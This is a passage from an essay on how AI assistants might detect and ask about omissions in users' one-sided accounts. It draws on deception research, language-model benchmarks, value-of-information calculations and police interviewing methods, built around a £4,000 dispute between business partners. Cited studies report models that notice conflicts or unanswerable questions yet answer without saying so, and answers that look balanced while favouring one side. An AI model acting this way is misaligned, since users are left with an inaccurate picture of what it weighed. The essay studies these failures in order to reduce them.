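These signs show only that something is missing. Stillwell and Baumeister's participants had nothing to hide, and neither did the people who left out symptoms in Bean and colleagues' medical study. An assistant should not treat a gap as evidence of dishonesty at this stage.

A full and fluent account may still leave something out. For *Being Hurt and Hurting Others* (2005), Wainryb, Brehl and colleagues collected two stories from each of 112 children and teenagers, one about being hurt by another child and one about hurting someone. The two kinds were equally long and detailed, although they differed in other ways.

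People are poor at telling liars from honest speakers, even when they can hear them talk. Autor describes a 2003 experiment by Kassin, Goldstein and Savitsky in which some participants carried out a mock theft of $100 and others only knocked on the door of the room. Other participants interrogated them, and observers listened to recordings. The observers judged 42% of the guilty suspects and 28% of the innocent ones to be guilty. With equal numbers of each, that is 57% accuracy, compared with 50% for random guessing. An assistant has less evidence than those observers because it has only the user's text.

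Suspicion can make people behave in ways that seem to confirm it. In one study, some interrogators had heard beforehand that 80% of suspects were guilty, and others that only 20% were. Observers, who heard only the recordings, thought the suspects questioned by the first group sounded more defensive. They also judged 40% of those suspects guilty, compared with 30% of the others, though this difference could be due to chance. An assistant that treats the user as a probable liar may get guarded replies and mistake them for evidence of lying.

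### What language models notice

Language models have found it surprisingly hard to spot omissions. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models by giving them an original document and a copy with about a tenth of the lines or numbers deleted, then asking them to list what was missing. The documents were poems, number sequences and proposed changes to computer code. For the poems, the prompt described a student reciting from memory who wanted to know which lines they had skipped.

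The score combines precision and recall in the same way as answer coverage in VagueBench, so a model cannot score well by repeating the whole original. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 71.2 out of 100. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 69.6 and GPT-4o 42.0, and no model scored above 40 on the code. A simple program that compares the two versions would have found every deletion.

The models were much better at finding added lines than missing ones. When the researchers inserted lines from Harry Potter into the poems instead of deleting lines, the three models they tested scored about 99.5, compared with between 30 and 74 on deleted lines. Models also tended to do worse when fewer lines were missing. This is a bad sign for the £4,000 message, where the right answer depends on one omission.

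Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is *attention*, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text as it processes each new piece. Unlike a strange line in a poem, a deleted line leaves the model nothing to attend to. To test this, they marked each deletion with the words "missing line". Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average rose from 66.9 to 83.3, and GPT-4.1-mini's from 35.5 to 52.1. The result fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because showing a model where to look would make the task easier whatever the cause.

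All 14 models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. But the task was easier than finding a gap in a user's story, because the models were given the complete original. An assistant asked about what happened between two business partners has no complete version to compare with the user's account.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) examines language models that check AI-written clinical notes for errors. The checker can quote a wrong dose from the note but has no text to quote for an omission. Marking gaps cannot help, because anyone who knew where to put the markers would already have found the gaps. In one part of the study, a verification panel upheld 32.2% of suspected wrong doses, 24.6% of suspected fabrications and only 6.1% of suspected omissions. Some of the rejected omissions may have been real but hard to confirm.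 Others were probably false alarms, which in a conversation would lead an assistant to ask pointless questions.

The researchers also ran an automated search for better instructions to give the checker. The best-performing prompt had the checker go through a list of expected items and confirm that each was present. This turns a search for something missing into a series of ordinary checks, which models are good at. The table of conditions for theft works the same way. But a clinical note has fairly standard contents, while an assistant judging a dispute has to work out the list itself, and it won't notice that an account leaves out permission unless it thinks to put permission on the list.

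### Noticing a problem without mentioning it

An assistant may recognise a problem and still give an answer that ignores it. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) reports this behaviour on questions that cannot be answered from the information given. Leading models did well on solvable questions but often gave definite answers to the unanswerable ones, sometimes after recognising that the question was underspecified. Ordinary reinforcement learning made them better at detecting missing information and at declining to answer, but they still declined less often than they detected a problem.

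*Silent Arbitration* (Lee, Kum and colleagues, 2026) measured a similar gap with conflicting instructions. The researchers gave five small and mid-sized models two opposing roles of equal standing, such as representing both the buyer and the seller. When asked directly whether the roles were compatible, the models acknowledged a conflict in 72% of responses. When given an ordinary task, they stated the conflict in only 22%. In another 36% they mentioned some tension without saying that the roles were incompatible, and in the other 42% they mentioned nothing.

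Answers that looked balanced often favoured one side. Another language model, acting as judge, classified 30% of the responses as compromises, but 35% of those still leaned towards one role. With buyers and sellers, 62% of the compromises favoured the buyer. A user who reads a compromise could easily assume that the assistant had weighed both sides equally.

The 72% may overstate how much the models notice while they work. Asking whether two roles are compatible draws attention to the conflict, so a model could recognise it then without having noticed it during the task. In *Hidden Commitment*, Assefa and Cho (2026) gave a very small model, Qwen 0.8B, pairs of documents that contradicted each other. They found a pattern in its internal activity that showed which document its answer would follow. A related internal signal was stronger when the documents disagreed than when they agreed. So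 the conflict affected the model's processing, whether or not the answer mentioned it.

Across 1,500 cases in which the model was told to describe any disagreement between documents before answering, it did so in 35.3%. In one case, the documents dated the first Pokémon game to 1996 and 1989, and the model answered 1989 without mentioning the conflict. Assefa and Cho then took 109 cases in which the instruction had failed and altered the model's internal activity directly, which produced a disclosure in 46. They conclude that choosing a source and disclosing the conflict depend on different internal states. The disclosure result comes from a single model, far smaller than the ones people use for advice, so it may not apply to those larger models.

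All three studies used problems that were visible in the prompt, such as a contradiction or an unanswerable question. The £4,000 message is harder because it contains no contradiction and seems answerable. The studies still suggest that asking a model what is missing will reveal more than waiting for it to mention it unprompted. They also give developers a reason to check the model's reply as well as its reasoning, because an assistant might note in its reasoning that nothing rules out a prior agreement and still tell the user that the partner stole the money.

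## Choosing to ask, look up, answer or decline

An assistant that finds a gap in what the user has said still has to decide whether it is worth asking about. In the £4,000 case, the assistant does not know whether the partner had permission or which bank holds the account, but only the permission matters. Decision theory's standard way to distinguish such facts is the *value of information*, which is how much the expected outcome improves if the assistant learns a fact before deciding.

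The usual sources for the idea are Raiffa and Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961) and Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966). Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply it to language models. For a question q, the formula is:

VoI(q) = Σ P(y) × V(after y) − V(now)

Here y is a possible answer to the question, P(y) is the chance of getting it, and V is the expected score of the best action the assistant can take given what it knows at that point. The assistant works out the value of each question it could ask and subtracts a penalty for the user's time and effort. It asks the question with the highest remaining value if that value is positive, and otherwise acts on what it already knows. A question has no value if every possible answer leads to the same action, as with the name of the bank.

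Doctors face the same choice when they consider ordering a test. Pauker and Kassirer, in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), derived two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease. The doctor should withhold treatment without testing if the probability is below the lower threshold, treat without testing if it is above the higher one, and test only if it is in between. The thresholds depend on how reliable and risky the test is and on the benefits and risks of the treatment. Suppose an abnormal result would put the chance of disease at 98% and a normal result at 76%. A doctor who would treat at 76% has no use for the test, even though its result would change the estimate.

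### The £4,000 message in numbers

Let p be the chance of an innocent explanation, such as the March agreement. The scores below are illustrative, and someone else could reasonably choose different ones.

| Reply | If there is an innocent explanation | If there is none |
|---|---|---|
| Blame the partner | −30 | +10 |
| Clear the partner | +10 | −20 |
| Conditional verdict | +2 | +2 |

A false accusation scores worst because it could end the business. A question costs 1.

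Blaming the partner has an expected score of 10 − 40p, and clearing the partner has one of 30p − 20. At p = 0.3, these are −2 and −11, so the best reply without asking is the conditional verdict, which scores 2. If one question would settle the matter, the assistant could then give the right verdict and score 10. That gain of 8 points exceeds the 1-point penalty for asking, so the assistant should ask.

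If an innocent explanation is very unlikely, the best reply without asking is to blame the partner, and asking first improves on that by only 40p. When p is below 0.025, this is less than the penalty for asking, so the assistant should answer without asking. It should likewise clear the partner without asking when p is above about 0.967. The range in which it should ask is wide because a wrong verdict lowers the score far more than a question does. If the user were only curious and every score in the table were a tenth as large, the question would be worth 0.8 at p = 0.3, which is less than the penalty, so the assistant should not ask.

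The calculation so far assumes that the user answers truthfully. Suppose the user would reveal an innocent explanation only half the time. At p = 0.3, the assistant then has a 15% chance of hearing one. In the other 85% of cases it doesn't, and the chance that one exists falls to about 0.18. Blaming the partner now scores 2.9, slightly more than the conditional verdict. The average score over both cases is 4, so the gain from asking falls from 8 to 2, which is still more than the penalty for asking. Asking is no longer worthwhile if the user would reveal the explanation less than about 42% of the time.

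Blaming the partner scores better here, which may seem wrong when there is still an 18% chance of an innocent explanation. Raising the penalty for a false accusation from 30 to 40 would be enough to make the conditional verdict the better reply again. A developer who uses scores like these should check which reply scores best in such cases before relying on them.

Dong and colleagues had language models estimate the probabilities and apply the rule themselves. In one experiment, the assistant played 20 Questions, guessing either an animal for 1 point or a patient's disease for 10. In an example with the same penalty per question in both games, the assistant kept asking about the disease after a rule based on confidence alone would have stopped. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a penalty of 0.05 per question, the method scored 5.01 across the two games, compared with 3.65 for the best simpler rule,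 which the researchers had tuned to that penalty.

The method did worse when the penalty for each question was high. At a penalty of 0.10 it scored 1.38, while the best simpler rule scored 2.28. At 0.20 it scored −0.96, when never asking would have scored 0. So it still asked too much when each question lowered the score most. The models' probability estimates may partly explain this, since they were noticeably less accurate for diseases than for animals.

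### Using disagreement between models

An assistant cannot directly observe p. *CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, August 2026) measures uncertainty by checking whether different models give the same answer. Five language models reply to a request, and a program groups the replies by meaning. It then calculates their *entropy*, −Σ s log s, where s is the share of replies in each group. Entropy is zero when all five models agree and rises as they split into more groups.

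A request counts as uncertain if its entropy is at least 0.45. A four-to-one split among the five models gives 0.50 with natural logarithms, so one disagreeing model is enough to make a request uncertain. Another model judges whether the request lacks essential information, and if its judgment conflicts with the entropy result, a further model decides. For requests that need a question, a model drafts three candidates and simulates the user's answer to each. The five models then reply to the request again given each simulated answer, and the system keeps the question that reduced entropy the most.

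Doing this in every conversation would be slow and take a lot of computation, so Yang and colleagues used it only to prepare about 10,000 training examples. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on these to decide by itself whether to ask. On three tests, it decided correctly in 82%, 87% and 65% of cases. An earlier method, ClariLM, scored 81%, 90% and 64% after training on about twelve times as many examples. In a comparison before the final stage of training, no longer picking questions by their effect on entropy cut the share of questions about the right topic from 55% to 43% on one test.

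CLAIM takes few resources to train a model to detect unclear requests, but it would probably help less with self-serving accounts. Five models given the £4,000 message could all answer that it was probably theft, and their agreement could be mistaken for certainty. Yang and colleagues added the separate judgement partly because models sometimes give the same answer to a request that lacks essential information. Here, that judgement would have to detect that permission was missing from the account, and CLAIM was not tested on users with a motive to leave things out.

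Entropy also doesn't measure stakes. Learning which of two cafés the user meant can reduce it as much as learning whether the partner is a thief. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) compared methods that aimed to reduce uncertainty with one based on the value of information. On ambiguous factual questions with GPT-5.4-mini, the uncertainty-reducing methods were about as accurate but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

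### What favours each option

Asking works best when the user knows the missing fact and it would change the verdict, as with the March agreement. If the verdict depends on what the partner was thinking, the assistant can suggest that the user ask the partner.

Checking files and records is better than asking when the user may misremember something. If the assistant has access to the old partnership agreement, it can find the clause on withdrawals in seconds. Records also depend less on how candid the user is, unless the user chose which ones to share. A web search can show what counts as theft in English law, but not what two business partners agreed.

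A conditional verdict is useful when the missing fact matters but can't be found by asking the user or checking available records. It also suits a user who has declined to answer a question, or who needs guidance before a meeting in ten minutes. It works less well when there are many unknowns, because the user has to find their own case in a long list of conditional answers.

The assistant should answer outright when the stakes are low, when the user can easily undo a mistake, or when the advice would be the same regardless of the missing fact. For example, it can simply say yes if a user asks whether to ask their partner what a transfer was for. It should not say yes so readily if the user asks whether to report their partner to the police, because the user cannot fully take back an accusation. The assistant can still recommend saving the bank statements while the facts are unclear, since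 that does no harm if the partner is innocent.

Declining is rarely the best choice. If declining scores 0 in the £4,000 case, it scores higher than both outright verdicts when p is between 0.25 and 0.67, but always lower than the conditional verdict. It makes more sense when even a conditional verdict would do damage. For example, the user might ask for a statement telling the firm's clients that the partner is a thief, but refuse to say whether there was an agreement. The assistant can decline to write that statement and still help the user draft a private message to the partner.

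If the user adds that the partner is outside the door making threats, the assistant should first tell them to get somewhere safe and call the emergency services. Asking about March would delay that advice, and no answer would change it. It may still be worth asking "Are you somewhere safe now?", because the answer affects what the user should do next.

### Searching before asking

An assistant with tools should usually look up what it can before asking the user. *Improve plan mode prompt (#9968)*, which revised the planning mode instructions for OpenAI's coding tool Codex, separates facts the tool can discover from preferences only the user knows. Codex should first run targeted searches for discoverable facts. It should ask about them only if it finds several plausible candidates, if it still lacks something it needs, or if the uncertainty is actually about what the user wants the product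 to do. It should ask about preferences early, offering two to four options and recommending one. If the user doesn't reply, it should use the recommended option and record it as an assumption in the plan.

The same division works for disputes. An assistant with access to the firm's accounts could first look for earlier payments from the partner. If it found that the partner had paid in £4,000 the previous summer, it could ask whether the user and the partner had agreed how to repay it. That question is easier to answer than a general one about permission, and harder to avoid. The assistant should search only what the user has given it access to for this purpose. Reading years of private messages isn't worth doing just to save the user one short reply.

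An assistant can also put off asking the user a necessary question by searching instead. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 211 research questions that contained 463 deliberate ambiguities, or about 2.2 each. The models could search the web, ask a simulated user or answer. No model averaged more than 0.84 questions to the user per task, and Qwen3.6-Max averaged only 0.07.

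For nine of the models, Tao and colleagues compared how often each approach got past an ambiguity. Searching and then asking succeeded 93.4% of the time, compared with 56.5% for guessing with little searching and 51.9% for searching repeatedly before guessing. The researchers think a model that keeps searching has often already found several candidates, so it has reason to suspect that the request is ambiguous but still doesn't ask.

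These figures exaggerate the benefit of asking because the simulated user, like the one in VagueBench, could always supply the missing detail. Models may also have searched more on the harder questions, which would explain some of the poor results for repeated searching. But the advantage of asking was large for every model, and more searching could not have found a fact that only the user had.

A prompt that warned the models about ambiguity made them much better at detecting it, but their final accuracy rose only from 28.6% to 33.7% on average. Claude Opus 4.7 asked nearly twice as many questions but became slightly less accurate.

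### Ask first, or answer and let the user correct it

People who favour answering before asking point out that most requests don't need a question. If the assistant states its assumptions, the user can use the answer at once when they are right and correct them in a sentence when they are wrong. A question delays every user, including those whose request the assistant had already understood. This is roughly the view behind OpenAI's guideline to attempt most requests first.

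Nguyen-Hien and colleagues provide the best evidence for it. They tested assistants on ambiguous questions, both when the first answer ended the conversation and when a simulated user could correct an answer that missed the point. Their method, REVOIR, estimates the value of asking and the value of answering, and counts what the assistant would learn from a correction toward the value of answering. When corrections were possible, REVOIR asked fewer questions, and the total number of questions and corrections also fell. The other methods did not adapt, and their totals rose. With two larger models, REVOIR also gave the most accurate answers when users could correct it.

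Extra conversation can also make an assistant's work worse, even though in theory extra information never lowers the expected score, because the assistant can ignore it. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek-V4. Adding clarifying discussion that changed neither the task nor the right answer lowered accuracy by 4.43 percentage points, and all eight models got worse. An unnecessary question may therefore reduce accuracy as well as take up the user's time. GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek-V4 held up well on programming tasks, which suggests that developers can reduce this effect.

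Questions can make users less careful too. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment in which 180 people used an assistant for everyday decisions, such as choosing a flat or planning a trip. The assistant asked half of them two questions about their preferences before it replied. Everyone received three recommendations, two of which broke a requirement the participant could see.

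People who had answered questions were more satisfied, but they spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing each reply, compared with 81 in the other group. They accepted 52% of the faulty recommendations unchanged, compared with 39% in the other group. They were also more likely to accept a fault when it concerned a topic the assistant had asked about. Being asked probably made them feel understood, and so less inclined to check. A user who has answered a question about withdrawals might trust the verdict on the £4,000 too much.

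Zheng and colleagues' experiment shows what happens to the mistakes that remain when an assistant asks questions. Because they planted the same number of faults in both groups, it doesn't measure the main benefit of asking, which is that the assistant should make fewer mistakes.

The first reason to ask before answering is that models handle corrections badly. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that polishes a memo for a "review", which it assumes is a board meeting. The user then explains that the memo is for engineers who need to know why a product launch failed. The assistant adds the causes of the failure but keeps the upbeat tone it had chosen for the board.

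The researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash the same information in different orders. When the clear version of the request came first, Pro succeeded 50.0% of the time and Flash 55.4%. When the ambiguous version came first and the clarification second, success fell to 42.8% for Pro and 45.7% for Flash. Part of the difference may come from the order alone, because models can give more weight to whatever they read last. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the results, including its own.

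Laban and colleagues found a larger difference in their study of instructions given a piece at a time. Models scored 30.9 on average when they first attempted an answer in the first fifth of a conversation, and 64.4 when they waited until the last fifth. The comparison covers only two of the six kinds of task, because on the other four the models nearly always tried to answer immediately. Waiting may not have caused the whole difference, since some conversations may have been easier from the start.

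A user's correction can also be wrong. *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026) reports that DeepSeek kept only 57% to 69% of its correct answers to answerable questions when users challenged them, depending on the kind of challenge. If an assistant first says that the withdrawal may have been legitimate, a user who wants to hear "theft" could talk it out of a sound verdict. Asking first doesn't remove that risk, but the user has no verdict to dispute while the assistant is still collecting facts.

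An assistant has more reason to ask first when it is about to do a lot of work based on assumptions. GitHub (2026) added a planning mode to the command-line version of Copilot, its coding assistant, that asks clarifying questions before writing any code. The company called it one of its most requested features. Users switch the mode on themselves, so its popularity doesn't show that they want questions before every small request. In *ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025), ten models got substantially worse at deciding when to ask and when to answer as conversations lengthened, and struggled when users gave vague or contradictory replies.

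The £4,000 scores make the disagreement more precise. Suppose again that p = 0.3, and that the assistant blames the partner straight away. If there was an agreement in March, the user may then say so, which takes 1 off the score, just as answering a question does, and the assistant clears the partner. If the user is as likely to volunteer the agreement after the verdict as to admit it when asked, answering first scores slightly better, because a correct verdict takes no time to correct. But if the verdict makes the user even about seven percentage points less likely to mention the agreement, asking first scores better.

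A drop of that size seems likely when the verdict favours the user, because correcting the mistake would mean giving up a ruling they wanted. The calculation is also biased towards answering first, because it assumes that the assistant recovers fully from its mistake and that the user has not yet acted on it. For a request about a restaurant or a memo, the user wants the mistake fixed and will usually point it out, so answering with a stated assumption is often better. For accusations like the one against the partner, the choice between the two policies depends mostly on how often people volunteer a fact that would overturn a verdict in their favour, which none of these experiments measured.

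## How to ask: methods from investigative interviewing

Whether a user mentions an awkward fact probably depends partly on how the assistant asks. Police have long faced the same problem, because they need facts from people who have forgotten them, think them irrelevant or would rather keep quiet. Many forces have trained officers to seek confessions, but others have switched to interviews that aim for an accurate account, whoever it helps.

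### From confessions to information

The best-known *accusatorial* method is the Reid technique, which comes from the manual most commonly taught to American police. An officer first judges whether a person is lying, typically from unreliable signs such as avoiding eye contact. If the officer decides the person is guilty, an interrogation follows. The officer rejects denials, exaggerates or invents evidence, and offers sympathetic excuses for the crime to make confessing easier.

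Under this pressure, people sometimes confess to crimes that never happened. *Interview and interrogation methods and their effects on true and false confessions* (Catlin, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) describes the case of Medell Banks, an American who was questioned for several days about a missing baby. He confessed that the child had been born alive and buried near his property. Doctors later found that his estranged wife could not have been pregnant. About 12% of the more than 3,500 known wrongful convictions in the United States involved a false confession.

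England and Wales changed how police interview suspects after a series of notorious false confessions. A 1984 law required police to record interviews with suspects in custody and gave judges more freedom to exclude confessions obtained by coercion. In 1992 police introduced PEACE, an *information-gathering* model in which officers build rapport, ask open questions and may not deceive suspects. Norway, Australia and New Zealand have adopted similar methods.

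Researchers usually compare accusatorial and information-gathering interviews by accusing students of cheating. An actor persuades half of the students to share an answer during a test, and an interviewer then accuses all of them, so the researchers know which confessions are true. Meissner, Redlich and colleagues (2014), in *Accusatorial and information-gathering interrogation methods and their effects*, combined three samples, with 215 participants, that compared the two approaches directly. Information-gathering produced more true confessions (g = 0.64) and fewer false ones (g = −0.77). Hedges' g expresses a difference in standard deviations. Converted to odds ratios, the odds of a true confession were about 2.9 times as high with information-gathering, and the odds of a false one were about 0.28 times as high. Both confidence intervals came close to zero, so a few more studies could have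 changed the result.

Catlin and colleagues updated the review with 29 experiments. The odds of a false confession were 4.41 times as high with accusatorial methods as with information-gathering ones (95% confidence interval 1.77 to 10.97). If 10% of innocent people confessed to an information-gathering interviewer, about 33% would confess to an accusatorial one. Information-gathering still produced more true confessions, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. Compared with asking people directly whether they had done it, information-gathering raised the odds of a true confession 2.43 times, with no significant change in false confessions. This is some reason for an assistant to prefer a question about the history of the money to a blunt "Did you agree to this?"

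Meissner and colleagues found that both approaches were associated with about the same increase in confessions in real police interviews. Nobody could check which of those confessions were true, so an officer who only counted confessions would see little reason to change methods.

Kindness can be as suggestive as pressure. In one experiment that Catlin and colleagues reviewed, interviewers wrongly accused 219 students of crashing a computer by pressing a forbidden key. They told some students that it was just an accident and not to worry, and told others that they might have delayed the whole project. The reassured students were more than four times as likely to confess. Not every experiment favours the gentler approach, and in another, with 120 participants, a friendly interviewer got more false confessions than a stern one. An assistant that writes "I'm sure you two had some arrangement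 and it just slipped your mind" could similarly lead an honest user to agree to something that never happened.

Nearly four-fifths of these experiments used college students, and all of them counted confessions, which an assistant is not trying to obtain. Evans and Meissner (2013) measured relevant information, which is closer to what an assistant needs. Among 103 students who had either seen a minor breach of the rules or taken part in a more elaborate cheating scheme, information-gathering drew out more of it than accusation did. A review by Kassin and Cleary (2025) also attributes false confessions partly to interrogation tactics and recommends reforms.

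### Interviewers who have already decided

Police often make up their minds before an interview starts. In a study of 1,067 interviews with British suspects, cited in *I think you did it!*, the interviewers were already certain of the suspect's guilt in 73% of cases.

*Behavioral confirmation in the interrogation room* (Kassin, Goldstein and Savitsky, 2003) reports a mock-theft experiment with 52 interrogators. Those who expected guilt chose more questions that presumed it, used more interrogation techniques and pushed harder for a confession. They put particular pressure on innocent suspects, perhaps because these suspects kept denying the theft.

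An assistant can presume that the user or the person they are accusing is guilty. If it asks "What did your partner say when you caught them?", it assumes the partner is a thief and invites the user to add more evidence against them. Asking "What are you not telling me?" assumes the user is lying. The assistant can avoid both assumptions by asking how the partners usually handled money.

### The PEACE model, stage by stage

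PEACE stands for planning and preparation; engage and explain; account, clarification and challenge; closure; and evaluation. The College of Policing's *Investigative interviewing* (2013), the official guidance for police in England and Wales, describes each stage.

During planning, the interviewer decides what they need to learn. For a suspect interview, the written plan lists the points needed to prove the offence and any possible defences. An assistant does the same when it lists the conditions for theft and marks which ones the user's account supports. This takes none of the user's time, and it makes the assistant consider whether the person had permission before it says anything about blame.

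The interviewer next engages the person and explains the purpose of the interview and what it will cover. An assistant can explain why it is asking questions in one sentence, such as "Whether this is theft depends on what the two of you had arranged, so I'd like to ask about that first." Engaging the user requires more care. If the assistant opens with "What a betrayal", the user has to contradict a sympathetic listener to mention March. "That must have been a worrying thing to find" acknowledges how the user feels without accepting the accusation.

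In the account stage, the person tells the story in their own words without interruption. The interviewer then divides the story into topics, asks about them one at a time, and raises anything in the plan that the person has not covered. The interviewer challenges inconsistencies only after that, taking each one separately and avoiding a raised voice or inflammatory language. Waiting gives the person a chance to clear up an apparent contradiction without having to defend themselves.

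At closure, the interviewer summarises what the person has said, accepts corrections, answers questions and explains what will happen next. For an AI assistant, the next step is usually to give its verdict.

In the final stage, evaluation, the interviewer compares the account with the rest of the investigation and considers whether anything more needs doing. An assistant would return to its list of conditions and check which ones the user's answers have settled. For example, if the user has sent a long, friendly reply that doesn't mention permission, the assistant would still treat that condition as open.

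Officers found these methods hard to learn. *Bringing PEACE* (The Police Chief, 2017) reports that a three-year study published in 2001 concluded that officers were expected to learn too much in a one-week course. Police have taught the PEACE model in tiers since 2003. A single line telling a language model to ask open questions may not achieve much either, just as a prompt to ask more did not teach Qwen3.5-27B when to ask.

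The Association for the Prevention of Torture's *Principles on Effective Interviewing for Investigations and Information Gathering* (2021) are an international statement of the same approach. They are called the Méndez Principles after Juan Méndez, a former UN Special Rapporteur on torture, who co-chaired the committee of experts behind them. The six principles cover the scientific, legal and ethical foundations of interviewing; its practice; vulnerable people; training; accountability; and implementation by states. They do not prescribe PEACE or any other model, but like PEACE, they aim to learn facts, not to get a confession.

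The principles are for police, soldiers and other officials, but some of the advice also suits an AI assistant. Interviewers should actively look for explanations beyond their first assumption, including innocent ones. They should also avoid sounds, gestures or questions that the person could take as agreement or disagreement. In a chat, a user could take an opening such as "Wow, that's awful" as agreement.

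### Helping people remember

The *cognitive interview* is a set of techniques for helping witnesses remember more. The psychologists Ronald Fisher and Edward Geiselman developed it from research into memory. The interviewer first asks the witness to return mentally to the scene. In an example from the College of Policing, the interviewer might ask someone who saw an incident on the way to work how they felt when they got into the car, what the weather was like and how heavy the traffic was. The witness then reports everything they can recall, however trivial it seems. The interviewer may also ask for the events in a different order, such as backwards, or from the viewpoint of someone else who was there.

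*The Cognitive Interview* (Memon, Meissner and Fraser, 2010) reviews 25 years of research on the method, including 65 laboratory experiments. Witnesses interviewed this way recalled many more correct details and made slightly more errors.

An assistant can use the first technique by asking a single question. A user who has genuinely forgotten the March agreement may remember it when asked, "When did the two of you last talk about the firm's cash, and what prompted it?" The other techniques are less useful here. Telling the story backwards would be tedious to type, and small visual details don't affect whether the withdrawal was theft. Asking for the partner's point of view may help for a different reason, since it prompts the user to give the partner's explanation.

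### The order and wording of questions

Interviewers start with the question that influences the answer least, then become more specific:

1. A free account: "Tell me what happened."
2. Open questions about one topic: "Tell me how the two of you have handled money in the business."
3. Specific questions about what is still missing: "When did your partner pay that in?"
4. A summary for the person to correct.

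The order matters because a specific question reveals information. Someone who hears the word "loan" may then describe a payment as one, and the interviewer can't tell whether they would have done so unprompted. The Association for the Prevention of Torture warns that suggestive questions can contaminate a person's memory as well as their account. Open questions reduce this risk and tend to bring out more detail. Specific questions can then fill the gaps, but if they come first, they may limit the person's answers to what the interviewer has already thought of.

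A summary can also introduce mistakes. If the assistant writes "So your partner took your £4,000," it has turned joint money into the user's money, and a user who likes that version has no reason to object. The summary should use neutral verbs and include the facts that help the partner.

The College of Policing warns against three kinds of question, which cause different problems.

| Kind | Example | Problem |
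|---|---|---|
| Leading | "You never agreed to this, did you?" | It supplies the answer, and here it is the one the user wants to give |
| Compound | "Had you discussed withdrawals, and is there anything in writing?" | A "no" could answer either part |
| Forced-choice | "Was it your money or your partner's?" | The right answer may be missing, because the money could belong to the firm |

A question can be leading without sounding like it. The College points out that even "What did he look like?" introduces new information if the witness has not mentioned a man. "What did you agree in March?" likewise assumes an agreement the assistant has only guessed at. "What, if anything, had you agreed about withdrawals?" avoids the assumption, though it is still easy to answer "nothing".

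Lists of options suit questions about preferences, like those in Codex's planning mode, because a user can reject them all. When a question is about facts, people may guess or choose the option nearest to the truth. In a dispute, they may also choose the option that sounds most favorable to them.

### The £4,000 conversation, badly and well

The user has written, "My business partner took £4,000 from our joint account without a word. Is this theft?"

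In the poor version, the assistant asks, "Did you give your partner permission, or did they just help themselves, and have you told the bank?" The user answers, "No, they just took it." That fairly describes the day of the withdrawal, so the user need not feel dishonest. The assistant then asks, "So you never agreed to anything like this?" and the user, who has now told the story twice, writes, "Never." The assistant concludes that the partner probably committed theft.

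These questions have left the assistant worse off than if it had not asked. The user has now denied any agreement outright and can't mention March without admitting that the denial was false. The assistant also has what looks like direct evidence that the partner had no permission, so it will give its wrong verdict more confidently.

In the good version, the assistant writes, "That must have been worrying to find. Whether it's theft depends a lot on how the two of you normally deal with money. Could you tell me about any earlier dealings, such as money either of you has put in, lent or taken out?"

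The user replies, "We each draw £1,500 a month. They also put in £4,000 last summer when we were short." The amount matches the withdrawal, so the assistant asks, "What have the two of you said about that £4,000 since then?" The user answers, "In March I said they could have it back when there was enough cash. But there isn't, and we've got rent due on Friday."

The assistant then summarises: "So your partner lent the business £4,000, and in March you agreed they could take it back once there was enough cash. They've now withdrawn it without telling you, and you think it was too soon. Is that right?" The user confirms this but adds that they and their partner never settled what "enough" meant. The assistant can now say this is probably not theft, because the partner seems to have believed they were entitled to the money. It can also say the partner should have given notice, and suggest that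 the two agree how to cover Friday's rent and how much cash to keep in the account.

The first question works because it covers both partners and asks about ordinary business events. It doesn't suggest that the user has hidden anything or that an agreement exists. The examples of lending and withdrawing give the user a hint, but without them a hurried user might answer only about monthly pay. The question also makes it harder for a motivated user to leave March out, whether by accident or on a technicality.

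The question would be useful even if there had been no agreement. If the user replied that neither partner had ever lent the firm money or withdrawn any without asking, the case for theft would be stronger. But a user determined to hide the loan could give the same reply, however the question was worded.

### Holding back what the assistant knows

Police sometimes test a suspect's account by asking questions before revealing their evidence, a technique called the *strategic use of evidence*. Suppose officers have camera footage of a suspect in a shop on the afternoon of a theft. They ask the suspect to describe the afternoon, then ask which shops they visited, before mentioning the footage. By then, an innocent person will probably have mentioned the shop, while a guilty person is more likely to have left it out or denied going there, and then has to explain why.

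The Association for the Prevention of Torture gives another reason to wait before revealing evidence. If the interviewer reveals it too early, the person's answers may reflect what they have just learned, or what they think they should say, instead of what they remember.

An assistant with access to the firm's bank records could do something similar. It could find the £4,000 the partner paid in last summer and, without mentioning it, ask the user whether the partner had ever put money into the business. If the user said no, the assistant would know the user's version of events was unreliable. This would probably expose some users who were hiding the loan.

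Withholding evidence to test a user is still a bad way to treat them. A police suspect knows they are under investigation, has been cautioned about how their answers may be used, and has a right to a lawyer. A user seeking advice has none of these protections. The assistant is working for them, and they are entitled to know what it found in their records. If they discovered the test, they would have good reason to tell the assistant less in future. The test also wouldn't show whether a user who answered wrongly had lied or forgotten.

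The Méndez Principles contain a similar tension, since they allow interviewers to plan when to disclose evidence but forbid deceiving people with lies or partial truths. Police can follow both rules because suspects expect them to have evidence they have not yet shown, but users have no reason to expect that from an assistant.

The assistant can instead disclose the record and ask the user to explain it: "The account shows that your partner paid in £4,000 last June. What was that for?" A dishonest user could falsely call the payment a gift, but the question does not suggest an answer, and the assistant can give a conditional verdict if the explanation matters and remains unconfirmed. If the user's own recollection is particularly important, the assistant can ask for it before opening the records, when it has nothing to conceal.

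### What changes in a short chat

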